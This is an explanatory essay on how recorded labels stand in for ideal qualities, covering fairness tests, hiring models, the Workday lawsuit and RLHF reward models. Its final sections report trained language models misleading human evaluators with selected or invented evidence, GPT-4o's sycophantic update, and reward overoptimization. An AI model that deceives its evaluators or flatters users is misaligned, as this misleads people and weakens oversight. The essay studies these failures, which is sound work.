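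1. On data set aside for the purpose, the analyst converts the algorithm's score into a probability, separately for each outcome.
2. On further data, the analyst calculates how wrong these probabilities are for each person and each outcome.
3. A significance test checks whether the errors are larger for the impermissible outcome. If there are several acceptable outcomes, the test ranks all the outcomes for each person from best to worst predicted and compares the average rank of the impermissible one with the ranks that random shuffling produces.

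The algorithm passes if those errors are significantly larger. Any other result is inconclusive, because the sample may be too small. An analyst who tests several models or several impermissible outcomes has to meet a stricter standard of significance, because each extra test adds another chance of passing by luck.

Coston first applied the procedure to American law school applicants. A simple model used their admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades would be above the median. The acceptable outcomes were first-year grades, overall grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three acceptable outcomes for 46 per cent of people. It did not pass for race, recorded only as white or non-white, which was predicted better than all three for 91 per cent. A second model, trained to hide race, also did not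 pass.

The results for race need some caution, because 93 per cent of the people in the data were white. After the first step, a score with no information about anybody would give everyone a 93 per cent chance of being white and a 50 per cent chance of above-median grades. Its average squared error would be 0.065 for race (0.93 × 0.07) and 0.25 for grades, so it too would seem to predict race better, and it would not pass. Coston converts the scores separately so that such differences in frequency do not distort the comparison, but the conversion does not remove this distortion. A fairer test would compare how much each prediction improves on a guess from the overall frequency.

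There is other evidence of a problem with the first model. When it scored a random white applicant and a random non-white applicant, it gave the white applicant the higher score 89 per cent of the time. It scored a random person with above-median first-year grades higher than one with below-median grades only 63 per cent of the time. These comparisons do not depend on how common each outcome is. We can conclude very little from the inconclusive result for the model trained to hide race.

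Coston's second application used the COMPAS scores from Broward County. The acceptable outcome was a new arrest within two years, and the impermissible ones were being under 25 and being Black. COMPAS failed by a wide margin on age, though defendants under 25 are a minority, so the frequency problem arises again. It also failed on race, but very narrowly, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a limit of 0.025.

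With a slightly different sample, COMPAS might have passed the procedure's test for race. That would have been evidence that the scores predict arrests better than they predict race. It would not have shown that arrests are a good record of offences, since the procedure takes the acceptable outcomes as given, and it would not have covered the defendants whom judges kept in jail. The law school data have a similar gap, as grades depend partly on which school a student attended, and good grades at one school do not guarantee success at another.

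The procedure also checks only for faults that someone has named. A value-added model could pass because it predicts pupils' progress much better than it predicts their parents' income, yet still give its highest scores to teachers who spend the spring on practice tests. To detect this, a district would have to name practice-test skill as an impermissible outcome and measure it, for instance by giving pupils a second test on the same material in an unfamiliar format.

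## Hiring: competence without an agreed record of it

A school district that doubts its tests can give every pupil a second one. Most employers have no common test of how well people do their jobs, and whatever results they do have cover only the people they hired. An employer that wants a model to screen applications therefore has to decide which record will count as success. For a typical screening model, the six questions have these answers:

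1. Ideal quality: competence at the job, once the person has had time to learn it.
2. Recorded inputs: a résumé and an application form, sometimes with a test or an interview.
3. Recorded outcome: a supervisor's rating, sales, length of stay, promotion, or a recruiter's decision.
4. Assumed link: the outcome reflects competence more than circumstances, and the people the firm turned away would have done as well as similar people it took on.
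5. Decision: whom to interview and whom to reject.
6. What could show the link to be wrong: hiring some applicants whom the model ranks low, and comparing several outcomes for the same employees.

### Five possible labels

| Recorded outcome | What the employer assumes | How the assumption can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's rating | Supervisors know the work and apply one standard | Some mark harshly, or favour people like themselves |
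| Sales | Everyone has equally good customers | One district is richer than another |
| Retention | Good employees stay | The best ones get better offers elsewhere |
| Promotion | The firm promotes its most competent people | Managers overlook some of them, or no post is free |
| Recruiters' past choices | Recruiters recognise competence in a résumé | The model copies their mistakes |

Suppose one salesperson receives 200 enquiries a year and turns 10 per cent of them into sales, while a colleague receives 100 and turns 15 per cent into sales. The first makes 20 sales and the second makes 15, so a model trained on total sales will favour applicants who resemble the first, even though the second is more persuasive. The employer could train the model on the success rate instead, but that ignores any skill at finding new customers.

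Personnel psychologists call a recorded measure of success a criterion, and their difficulty in finding a good one the "criterion problem". Austin and Villanova's 1992 review of the problem goes back to 1917. A criterion is contaminated if it includes things other than competence, such as the number of enquiries, and deficient if it leaves out part of competence, such as finding customers. Jacobs and Wallach discuss these faults under content validity. As the sales example shows, removing contamination can make a criterion more deficient.

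The choice of criterion makes a large difference. *On the Interchangeability of Objective and Subjective Measures of Employee Performance* (Bommer et al., 1995) combined studies that measured employees' performance with both ratings and counts such as sales or output. The two correlated at only 0.39, even after statistical corrections, so a model trained on one would often rank people differently from a model trained on the other.

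### Supervisors' ratings and the validity of hiring methods

Most research on hiring uses supervisors' ratings. In *Comparative Analysis of the Reliability of Job Performance Ratings*, Viswesvaran, Ones and Schmidt (1996) put the average correlation between two supervisors' ratings of the same employee at 0.52. Zhou, Sackett and colleagues (2024) used more studies, weighted them differently and found a correlation of 0.65. It was lower for managers (0.57) than for other staff (0.68).

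If ratings follow a normal distribution, a correlation of 0.52 means that when one supervisor puts an employee in the top half, another supervisor agrees about 67 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. At a correlation of 0.65, the figure is about 73 per cent. Supervisors who agree may share a bias, like those at the harsh depot.

To find out how well a hiring method works, psychologists correlate its scores with such ratings and then usually correct the result upwards. One correction allows for random disagreement between supervisors. If r is the observed correlation and ρ the reliability of the ratings, the corrected value is

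r₁ = r / √ρ.

A test that correlates at 0.25 with ratings gets 0.35 if ρ is 0.52, and 0.31 if ρ is 0.65.

Another correction allows for range restriction. If a firm hires only people with high test scores, its employees' scores vary less than its applicants' scores did, which weakens the correlation. With U as the standard deviation among applicants divided by the standard deviation among employees,

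r₂ = U r₁ / √(1 + (U² − 1) r₁²).

For r₁ = 0.35 and U = 1.5, this gives 0.49. The two corrections together have almost doubled the original figure.

Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection*, argued that researchers had applied the range correction too freely. In most studies, psychologists test current employees who were not hired using that test, so their scores should vary nearly as much as applicants' scores would. Earlier reviews nevertheless took U from the few studies in which employers did hire by the test and applied it to all the others. The table compares the revised estimates with those Schmidt and Hunter published in 1998.

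| Hiring method | Schmidt and Hunter | Sackett and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| Sample of the work | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| Test of cognitive ability | 0.51 | 0.31 |
| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 |

In 2023, Oh, Le and Roth objected that existing employees can be a narrow group too. Employers hire on the basis of things related to the test, such as education, and weak employees tend to leave, so omitting the correction makes the estimates too low. To settle this, researchers would need to know how widely scores vary among applicants, which studies of existing employees seldom record. Sackett and colleagues seem right that the old figures were too high, but their new figures are too uncertain to justify two decimal places.

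Murphy and DeShon had already questioned the correction for disagreement in 2000. Two supervisors may see different parts of an employee's work and both be right, in which case their disagreement is not random error. All these figures also measure agreement with ratings, so if interviewers and supervisors both favour confident talkers, interviews will look more valid than they are, and neither correction fixes this.

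### How would the rejected applicants have done?

The range correction is meant to make up for missing data about people the firm turned away. The same gap affects learning algorithms, where it is called selective labels.

Suppose 1,000 people with an unbroken work history and 200 people with a gap of a year or more apply to a firm. It hires 100 from the larger group, of whom 60 do well, and 4 from the smaller group, of whom 2 do well. A model trained on these results predicts a success rate of 60 per cent for people without a gap and 50 per cent for people with one. But 70 per cent of the applicants with a gap would have done well if hired. The model's estimate for them is too low by chance, since a random sample of four from such a group contains two or fewer successes about 35 per cent of the time.

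If the firm follows the model, it hires nobody else with a gap, no new results come in, and the estimate stays at 50 per cent. If the model had instead overrated people with a gap, the firm would have hired more of them and discovered the mistake. So a firm that learns only from the people it hires tends to correct its overestimates but keep its underestimates.

According to *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025), some vendors deal with missing outcomes in ways that make matters worse. One is to train on the recruiter's decision, which exists for every applicant. Another is to count everyone the firm did not interview as a failure. If the firm in the example counted everyone it rejected as a failure, the success rates would become 6 per cent (60 of 1,000) for applicants without a gap and 1 per cent (2 of 200) for those with one, mostly because it had hired so few people with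 a gap.

### A learner that tries unfamiliar applicants

Li and colleagues treat hiring as a "bandit problem", named after slot machines. A gambler facing several machines has to divide the coins between the machine that has paid best so far and others that might turn out to pay better. Their exploring learner gives each applicant the score

predicted chance of success + α × B,

where B is larger the more the applicant's record differs from those in the training data. With α at 1.96, the score is roughly the top of a 95 per cent confidence interval. The learner is in effect judging each applicant by the most optimistic estimate that the data allow.

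In the example, a simple version of this score is about 0.70 for people without a gap (0.60 + 1.96 × 0.05) and 0.99 for people with one (0.50 + 1.96 × 0.25). The firm would therefore hire more people with a gap. If it hired 40 and 28 of them did well, the estimate would rise to 68 per cent, close to the truth. If only 12 did well, the estimate would fall to 32 per cent and the score to 0.46, and the firm would stop hiring from this group. By trying this group, it would have gained about 12 fewer good employees than if it had filled those 40 places from the familiar group.

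The study used 88,666 applications to an American Fortune 500 company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science. The company's recruiters rejected about 95 per cent of applicants after reading their résumés, and only about one in ten interviews led to a hire. Li and colleagues trained a supervised learner and an exploring learner on interviews from 2016 and 2017. Both learners then chose whom to interview from the 39,947 people who applied between January 2018 and April 2019. After every 100 applicants, each learner added the results of the people it had chosen to its training data, but only if the company had actually interviewed them.

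Both learners could see race, ethnicity and gender. In the applicant pool, 13 per cent of people were Black or Hispanic.

| Who chose the interviewees | Black or Hispanic | Women | Share whom the company would hire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 9.4% | 34% | 10% |
| Supervised learner | 4.2% | 41% | 32% (estimate) |
| Exploring learner | 24.3% | 38% | 27% (estimate) |

The learners chose many people whom the company never interviewed, so the researchers had to estimate the last column. They gave extra weight to the results of interviewees who resembled those people. For example, if recruiters interviewed one in twenty applicants of a given kind, each of those interviewees counted as twenty.

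This works only if recruiters did not use information missing from the data to pick better applicants. The company assigned applicants to recruiters at random, and some recruiters were much stricter than others. If recruiters had noticed strengths the data missed, the strict recruiters' interviewees should have done better than the lenient ones', but they did not. This makes the estimates fairly credible, although nobody has run either learner in a live hiring process at the company.

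The supervised learner found people whom the company wanted to hire, but halved the share of Black and Hispanic interviewees. The exploring learner more than doubled that share. Its estimated success rate was somewhat lower, but by the end of the period the two learners' rates were almost identical. When the exploring learner had no access to race, ethnicity and gender, 14 per cent of the applicants it chose were still Black or Hispanic. A supervised learner that had to match the make-up of the applicant pool did worse, with an estimated success rate of about 10 per cent. The researchers think the quota was too rigid, because it required about the same number of minority candidates from every batch, regardless of how strong the batch was.

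Li and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the recruiters. It ranked a random interviewee above a random rejected applicant 77 per cent of the time, while the supervised learner ranked people whom the company hired above other interviewees only 64 per cent of the time. The two figures cover different groups, so they are not strictly comparable, but a team that picked its target by predictive performance might choose to copy the recruiters. That would have been a mistake, because the company had hired 7 per cent of the interviewees whom only the imitator ranked in its top quarter, compared with 18 per cent of those whom only the supervised learner ranked in its top quarter.

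"Success" in this study means the company made an offer after the interviews and the applicant accepted. The interviewers grade candidates on cultural fit as well as technical skill, so both learners learned the interviewers' preferences. Exploration reduces the selective labels problem but not label bias. If interviewers undervalued women, an exploring learner would learn this preference sooner and reproduce it.

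Evidence of job performance is scarce even at a company of this size. Only 296 of the 48,719 people in the training period had a performance rating. In a sample of 180 employees with ratings, those who most resembled the recruiters' usual choices were less likely to get a top rating. Scores from the two learners trained on hires were weakly and positively related to top ratings, but the estimate was too uncertain to distinguish from chance.

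### Amazon's abandoned tool

The evidence for the best-known failure of a hiring model comes from a single news report, *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), by the Reuters journalist Jeffrey Dastin. His five anonymous sources, all familiar with the project, said that a team had been building the tool since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. They said the team had made about 500 models for different jobs and places, and that the models had learned to recognise about 50,000 terms from résumés Amazon had received over ten years, mostly from men.

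According to these sources, the models marked down résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and graduates of two women's colleges. They gave weight to verbs such as "executed", which were more common on male engineers' résumés. Amazon edited the programs to ignore particular terms, but could not rule out that the models would sort people unfairly in other ways. It had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. Amazon told Reuters that its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates, but did not dispute that they had looked at the recommendations.

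Amazon has published no code, data or test results, so outsiders can't tell how large the penalties were. The report also doesn't identify the target variable. Old résumés don't record outcomes, so the models must have had something else to learn from. If the label was whether Amazon had hired the person, the models may have reproduced past recruiters' preferences. If they selected résumés similar to those of earlier applicants, they would have favoured men because most applicants were men, even if every past decision had been fair. The published evidence fits both explanations, which would need different remedies.

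### Résumé ranking by language models

An employer can now rank applicants without training a model, by giving a language model a job advertisement and résumés and asking for the best candidates. The third of the six questions then has no answer, because there is no recorded outcome serving as a label that the employer could inspect. The model's criteria for a good candidate come from its training text and from later training on human ratings of its answers.

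Some systems instead use a language model to turn each document into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and rank résumés by how close their embeddings are to the job advertisement's. An employer who relies on this ranking assumes that people whose résumés resemble the advertisement are competent. Workday, a widely used commercial personnel system, has a feature that compares résumés with job postings, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

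In *Gender, Race, and Intersectional Bias in Resume Screening via Language Model Retrieval*, Wilson and Caliskan (2024) tested three embedding models on more than 500 résumés in nine occupations, changing only the names. The models favoured names associated with white people in 85 per cent of the tests and names associated with Black people in 9 per cent. They favoured men's names in 52 per cent and women's in 11 per cent.

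Karvonen and Marks (2025) found the opposite bias in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*. They asked chat models whether to interview each candidate. When the request included realistic details, such as a description of the company and an instruction to accept only the top 10 per cent, the models favoured Black and female candidates, with interview rates differing by up to 12 percentage points. Simple instructions to avoid bias, which had worked in less detailed tests, did not reliably remove the difference. An employer therefore can't infer the direction of bias in its own system from an audit of another, especially since all these models are older than those now on sale.

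In both audits, a system succeeds if a candidate's name doesn't affect the ranking. This is a reasonable requirement, but a system that ranked résumés at random would also meet it. Neither audit tests whether the top-ranked candidates would do the job well. Testing that would require data on job performance, which the systems themselves don't use.

*AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (Xu, Li and Jiang, 2025) found a preference unrelated to demographic groups: language models tended to prefer résumés they had written to those written by people or other models. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60 per cent more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified applicants who wrote their own résumés. The ranking then partly measures which product an applicant uses, which no employer would have listed as part of competence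 and an audit of names would not reveal.

### Automated interviews

Other employers use AI to collect better records instead of judging the old ones. *Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,000 applicants for customer service jobs in the Philippines. A human recruiter interviewed some applicants, an AI voice agent interviewed others, and the rest were given a choice, with 78 per cent of them choosing the AI. The experiment changed the observation process, but human recruiters made the hiring decisions in every group, using the interview and a standardized test.

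Applicants assigned to the AI were 12 per cent more likely to receive an offer than those assigned to human interviewers, 18 per cent more likely to start work, and 17 per cent more likely to still be there after 30 days. These percentages compare all applicants, whether or not they got a job. Starts and 30-day stays rose by almost the same proportion, so the people who started were about as likely to stay in both groups. Filling more places without a higher rate of quitting is valuable to a recruitment firm, but a month's stay is weak evidence of how well the new staff dealt with customers.

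Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025) used a different outcome in *Better Together*, which was whether candidates passed a final interview with a person. They randomly assigned about 37,000 applicants for a junior programming job to résumé screening or to a process that began with an AI video interview. The final interviewers did not know which route a candidate had taken. They passed 53 per cent of the candidates who came through the AI interview and 29 per cent of those who came through résumé screening. The difference is large, and blinding the interviewers removed an obvious source of bias. But someone who does well in one interview will often do well in the next, regardless of how well they program. The study is therefore strong evidence that AI interviews predict human interviewers' verdicts better than résumés do, but weaker evidence that they predict job performance.

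### What American law asks of a proxy

Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, an employer may be liable for "disparate impact" if a practice that looks neutral excludes one group much more often than others and the employer cannot justify it. In 1978, four federal agencies adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which explain what a justification should contain. Under their rule of thumb, a group's selection rate indicates adverse impact if it is below four fifths of the rate for the group with the highest rate. The employer must then show the procedure's "validity and utility", according to the National Law Review.

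This demand applies directly to the choice of label. The Guidelines call for a criterion that represents important work behaviour or results. They allow production rate, error rate, absenteeism and length of service to be used without a full job analysis if the employer can show why these matter. They allow an overall performance rating only if a study of the job supports it. They also require precautions to keep supervisors' knowledge of test scores from influencing the ratings used to check the test.

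The four-fifths rule, applied to Li and colleagues' figures, would flag every method in the table. Recruiters interviewed Black and Hispanic applicants, combined, at about 60 per cent of the rate for white applicants, and the supervised learner would have interviewed them at 22 per cent of that rate. The exploring learner would have chosen Asian applicants at 40 per cent of the rate for Black and Hispanic applicants. In each case the company would have needed evidence that the method was valid, and its interviewers' approval would hardly have been enough, because it does not measure job performance.

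The Guidelines' future is now in doubt. In an opinion of 9 June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel (2026) told the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, that the Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the statute. The office called their process for validating hiring criteria "incomprehensible", according to JURIST's *DOJ legal opinion challenges EEOC ‘disparate impact’ policies* (2026). The opinion would also require applicants, rather than employers, to identify an alternative practice that does less harm and works equally well.

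The federal government's personnel office then removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules, effective 31 July, with limited effect on private employers, as NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations* (2026) explains. The EEOC also plans to rescind the Guidelines, and Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the agency has sent a proposal to the White House for review.

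The opinion did not change the statute or the regulations. An employment lawyer quoted in SHRM's *DOJ Opinion Calls Disparate Impact Theory Unconstitutional* pointed out that private plaintiffs can still sue and that courts continue to cite the Guidelines. If the EEOC withdraws the Guidelines, employers will still have to defend their methods in such suits, but with less official guidance on what counts as evidence that a proxy is related to the job.

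### Mobley v. Workday

The most prominent private suit is against Workday. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued in February 2023. He had applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that used Workday's software and says that all of them rejected him, some within hours. The court dismissed the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but let the disparate impact claim proceed. It also accepted, at that early stage, the argument that a software vendor can be liable as the employers' agent. Seyfarth's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) discusses the ruling on vendor liability.

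Much of the case concerns proxies. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, which the plaintiffs say could reveal race. According to Columbus' BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), they also allege that Workday trains its AI on employers' existing workforces, which Workday disputes. If so, the measure of a good applicant would be resemblance to current employees.

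On 6 March 2026 Judge Rita Lin held that applicants may bring disparate impact claims under the federal age discrimination law. She dismissed one cancer survivor's disability claim because it did not explain how the software could disadvantage the survivor. The plaintiffs' new version of the claim cites gaps in employment, medical leave and patterns consistent with treatment (HR Dive, 2026). Workday says its tools are not trained to use or identify race, age or disability. Even if that is true, the tools could still disadvantage people through proxies, since a model can penalize gaps in employment without any record of who was ill.

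The plaintiffs have had trouble getting the data they need to prove such an effect. In June, the court ruled that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's own bias tests, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*. The records that Workday handed over contain no ages, so the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, although more than 15,000 people have joined the age claim.

In September the plaintiffs asked the court to certify nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. Workday opposed this on 10 November and also asked the court to break up the age group. It argues that employers make the decisions, and that for most of the 15,000 there is no evidence that its AI ever scored them. It adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

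That comparison is weak evidence for either side. People applied through Workday more than 356 million times in 2024 and employers made about 27 million offers, about one for every 13 applications, so most applicants would have been rejected or heard nothing whatever the software did. A useful test would compare how often similarly qualified applicants from each group got through at employers with and without the feature. Judge Lin will hear both motions, which concern whether the applicants may sue together, on 9 March 2027. The court has yet to consider whether Workday's scores are related to competence.

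## Language models: human ratings in place of good answers

A language model that ranks résumés has never learned from records of who did a job well, but its developer has trained it on other labels. Before releasing a model, developers usually adjust it using people's ratings of its answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They want correct and helpful answers, but for most requests nobody has a record of which answers those are, so developers record which of two answers a person chose.

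1. Ideal quality: an answer that is correct and helps the person who asked.
2. Recorded inputs: a request and two possible answers.
3. Recorded outcome: the answer that a rater chose.
4. Assumed link: raters can tell which answer is better, they agree on what "better" means, and their choices reveal it.
5. Decision: which answers the language model becomes more likely to give.
6. What could show the link to be wrong: tasks whose answers someone can check independently, such as programs, or slower judgements by experts.

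### The reward model

*Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) described how a program could learn a task from a person's comparisons of short stretches of its behaviour, without a score from the task itself. OpenAI applied the idea to a language model in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). About 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, which the model learned to imitate. They also ranked sets of four to nine answers to the same request, so each ranking gave 6 to 36 pairwise comparisons.

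These pairs are the training data for a reward model, a supervised model that takes in a request with an answer and returns a number, r. The usual formula is

P(a preferred to b) = sigmoid(r(a) − r(b)), where sigmoid(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

If answer a has a reward of 2 and answer b a reward of 1, the model predicts that a rater will choose a 73 per cent of the time. A difference of 2 would give 88 per cent, and no difference 50 per cent. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice. In the first example, it is 0.31 if the rater chooses a and 1.31 if the rater chooses b. Both the prediction and the loss depend only on the difference between the rewards, so adding 10 to every reward would not change them.

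The language model then writes answers to further requests, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI also lowered each score by a penalty that grows as the language model's behavior departs from what it was before this training.

With enough data, the reward model learns how often raters choose a over b. The loss does not depend on whether a is the better answer. The raters' instructions therefore matter a great deal, and OpenAI changed them during its project. While labelling training data, the contractors put helpfulness first when it conflicted with other aims. In the final evaluation they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, because the researchers really cared about those. The researchers left the harder design choices to later work.

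### Do raters agree?

The contractors agreed with each other on 72.6 per cent of comparisons; random choices would agree on 50 per cent. An earlier project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), found 72 per cent. Taking the majority choice of three raters raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent. The researchers agreed with each other on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, but on about 95 per cent of those they had discussed.

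Raters may disagree on 28 per cent of pairs because some make mistakes or because they prefer different answers, and the agreement rates fit both explanations. Suppose one answer in each pair is better and each rater independently identifies it 83 per cent of the time. Two raters then agree 72 per cent of the time, and a majority of three agrees with a fourth person 78 per cent of the time, close to the observed figures. The same numbers follow if nobody makes a mistake and 83 per cent of people prefer one of the answers in each pair. The agreement after discussion suggests that many disagreements were oversights, although colleagues who talk may also give way to each other.

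The difference between divided raters and nearly indifferent ones matters when a single model has to serve everybody. If 60 per cent of raters always want a brief answer and 40 per cent always want a detailed one, the brief answer gets a reward 0.41 higher. It would get the same advantage if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose it 60 per cent of the time. In the first case, a model trained hard on this reward gives brief answers to the 40 per cent who want detailed ones. *Measuring the Machine* (Johnson, 2026) similarly criticises an evaluation measure, the "win rate" that OpenAI reported for its 2022 models, for collapsing diverse preferences into one number.

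### Labelling as measurement

The framework of Chew and colleagues offers a way to tell mistakes from differences of view by separating an item's true value from the item's difficulty, the rater's habits and passing circumstances. The version that allows a separate true value for each rater adds a component called relational alignment. If some raters' interpretations fit together better than others', particular pairs of people will keep accepting each other's labels.

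To test it, Chew and colleagues used 500 pairs of sentences. Four annotators had judged whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and had explained each answer. Two months later the same people reviewed all the labels and explanations, including their own, without knowing whose they were. An error can therefore mean either a label that differs from the consensus or one that its own annotator later rejected. The table shows how much each source contributes, as a standard deviation on the log-odds scale, where an increase of 1 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.

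| Source of variation | Label departs from consensus | Author rejects own label | Reviewer accepts a label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sentence pair | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.97 |
| The person who labelled it | 0.30 | 1.19 | 0.13 |
| The round of labelling | 0.22 | – | – |
| The person who reviewed it | – | – | 1.08 |
| The pairing of labeller and reviewer | – | – | 0.48 |

Errors depend mostly on the sentence when labels are judged against the consensus, but almost entirely on the annotator when they are judged against that annotator's own later opinion. Ambiguous sentences had about nine times the odds of a departure from the consensus, but part of that result is true by construction because Chew and colleagues identified ambiguity from the labels themselves. It is more telling that annotators were less likely to reject their own labels on ambiguous sentences, standing by readings that others did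 not share.

Chew and colleagues conclude that this task fits individual truths better than a single shared one. Their own test for this requires the annotator, and the pairing of annotator with sentence pair, to matter far more than the sentence pair itself, but the last column shows the reverse. Only the large differences between annotators support their conclusion, and with four annotators all these estimates are rough. A mixture of both kinds of truth seems the safer reading.

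The study did not cover choices between two chatbot answers, where taste probably plays a larger part. A developer could still use the same design by asking raters to review some of their choices weeks later. Choices that raters take back were probably slips, and more raters would average those out. When raters disagree and each stands by their choice, the developer has to decide whose preferences the model should follow.

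### Optimization against the proxy

In the other cases, the model scored people who existed independently of it. A hiring model's mistakes about an unusual kind of applicant do limited harm if few such people apply. A language model, however, writes the answers that the reward model scores, and training makes it write more of whatever scores well, whether because the answer is good or because the reward model overrates it. Teachers who drill pupils for a test respond to a measure in a similar way, but they do so because they notice the incentive, whereas here the training procedure itself produces the response.

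Suppose one answer in a thousand has a feature that the reward model overrates enough to score the answer above all ordinary ones. The fault hardly shows on a test set of ordinary answers. A developer who generates 10 answers and keeps the one with the highest reward will choose an overrated answer about 1 per cent of the time. This rises to 63 per cent with 1,000 answers and more than 99 per cent with 5,000. In the notation of the first section, optimization makes the inputs with the largest positive recording error b(X) common.

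Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this early on in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They connect it with Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Human labels were too expensive for the experiment, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of the raters. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimized a language model against a proxy while tracking the gold score.

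The gold score first rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. For the method of generating n answers and keeping the best, the gold score followed

R = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the proxy model and its data. The distance d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from the original one. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score peaks at 1 when d is 2, which means choosing among about 147 answers. Choosing among about 22,000 brings d to 3 and the gold score down to 0.75. Gao and colleagues fitted the formula to data with n up to 1,000 and then checked it successfully at 60,000.

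Random error in the proxy can't explain the fall. Suppose the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with the same variance. An answer that scores 3 above average is then, on average, 1.5 above average in true quality. Expected quality rises half as fast as the score, but it never falls as the score rises. A fall requires another kind of error, such as the proxy systematically overrating one type of answer.

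Larger reward models and more comparisons helped. Penalizing distance from the original model, a common remedy, only had the same effect as stopping training early and did not improve the gold score reached at a given distance. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, worked out how much additional comparisons can help. In their model, the achievable gain grows roughly with

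√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles log M, so it raises the ceiling by only about 41 per cent. Beyond the point where K reaches roughly log M, further optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The formula fitted their experiments closely, with up to 300,000 comparisons.

Both studies treat the gold model's ratings as the truth, so they measure what happens when a reward model imitates its raters imperfectly, but can't show what happens when the raters are wrong.

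### Raters who accept more wrong answers

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied that second problem using tasks with known answers. Small language models answered questions about long passages or wrote programs, both before and after RLHF. People had three minutes to judge each answer and ten minutes to judge each program.

After RLHF, people approved of the output 6 to 14 percentage points more often, but it was hardly more correct. With a reward model built for the reading questions, people accepted 65 per cent of wrong answers to them, up from 41 per cent. Their judgements on these questions were wrong 58.5 per cent of the time, which is worse than chance. The trained models had started to support wrong answers with selected or invented evidence, and to write programs that were harder to read and passed the simple tests people tried.

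Nobody had designed the rewards to produce this. But the programming reward was artificial. A program earned it by passing the two easiest tests for its task, a rule the researchers chose because their evaluators relied on similar tests. The models were also tiny by today's standards, and evaluators with more time might have caught more errors. The study is good evidence that rising approval can hide a lack of progress, but its percentages don't apply to current systems.

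### Flattery

People tend to like answers that agree with them. *Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (2026) argues that a rater who compares two answers will therefore often mistake agreement with the user for quality, and that no amount of preference data can fix this. The first claim is plausible, and the paper cites earlier experiments that support it. The second is too strong, because a developer could collect comparisons in which the user is wrong and the rater knows the right answer, and use them to train the reward model to distinguish agreement from quality.

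A slight bias among raters can become a strong one in the language model. Suppose raters choose a flattering wrong answer over a blunt correct one 54 per cent of the time. The reward difference is log(54/46), or 0.16. If the penalty for moving away from the original model has strength β, the best strategy multiplies the original odds of the flattering answer by e^(0.16/β). If the odds start even and β = 0.05, the trained model gives the flattering answer 96 per cent of the time.

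Whether this happens in practice is harder to establish. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) describes the earlier evidence as mostly observational. Some kinds of sycophancy, the field's usual word for flattery, increased after preference training, but it was often unclear whether the learned reward, the optimization method or both were responsible.

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began to withdraw on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts and anger, and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery.

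The checks before release did not stop it. The new model did well on the standard tests, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response. That response was a poor check, since it measured user approval, which was also part of the reward. Relying on it was like testing the depot model on more ratings by the same supervisors. The testers' concern was less specific, but it was more independent of the reward.

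Willison's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* quotes OpenAI's first explanation, that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". A thumbs-up records how someone feels when they read an answer, not how the advice worked out. The quoted statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, also conceded that one default personality can't suit 500 million weekly users. This is the problem of brief versus detailed answers on a larger scale.

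### Written principles

One remedy is to write down what a good answer is. OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged flattery before the April update. But none of OpenAI's pre-release tests measured flattery, so the principle had little effect. The company has since added such tests and promised to hold back releases over behaviour problems, even if users like the model.

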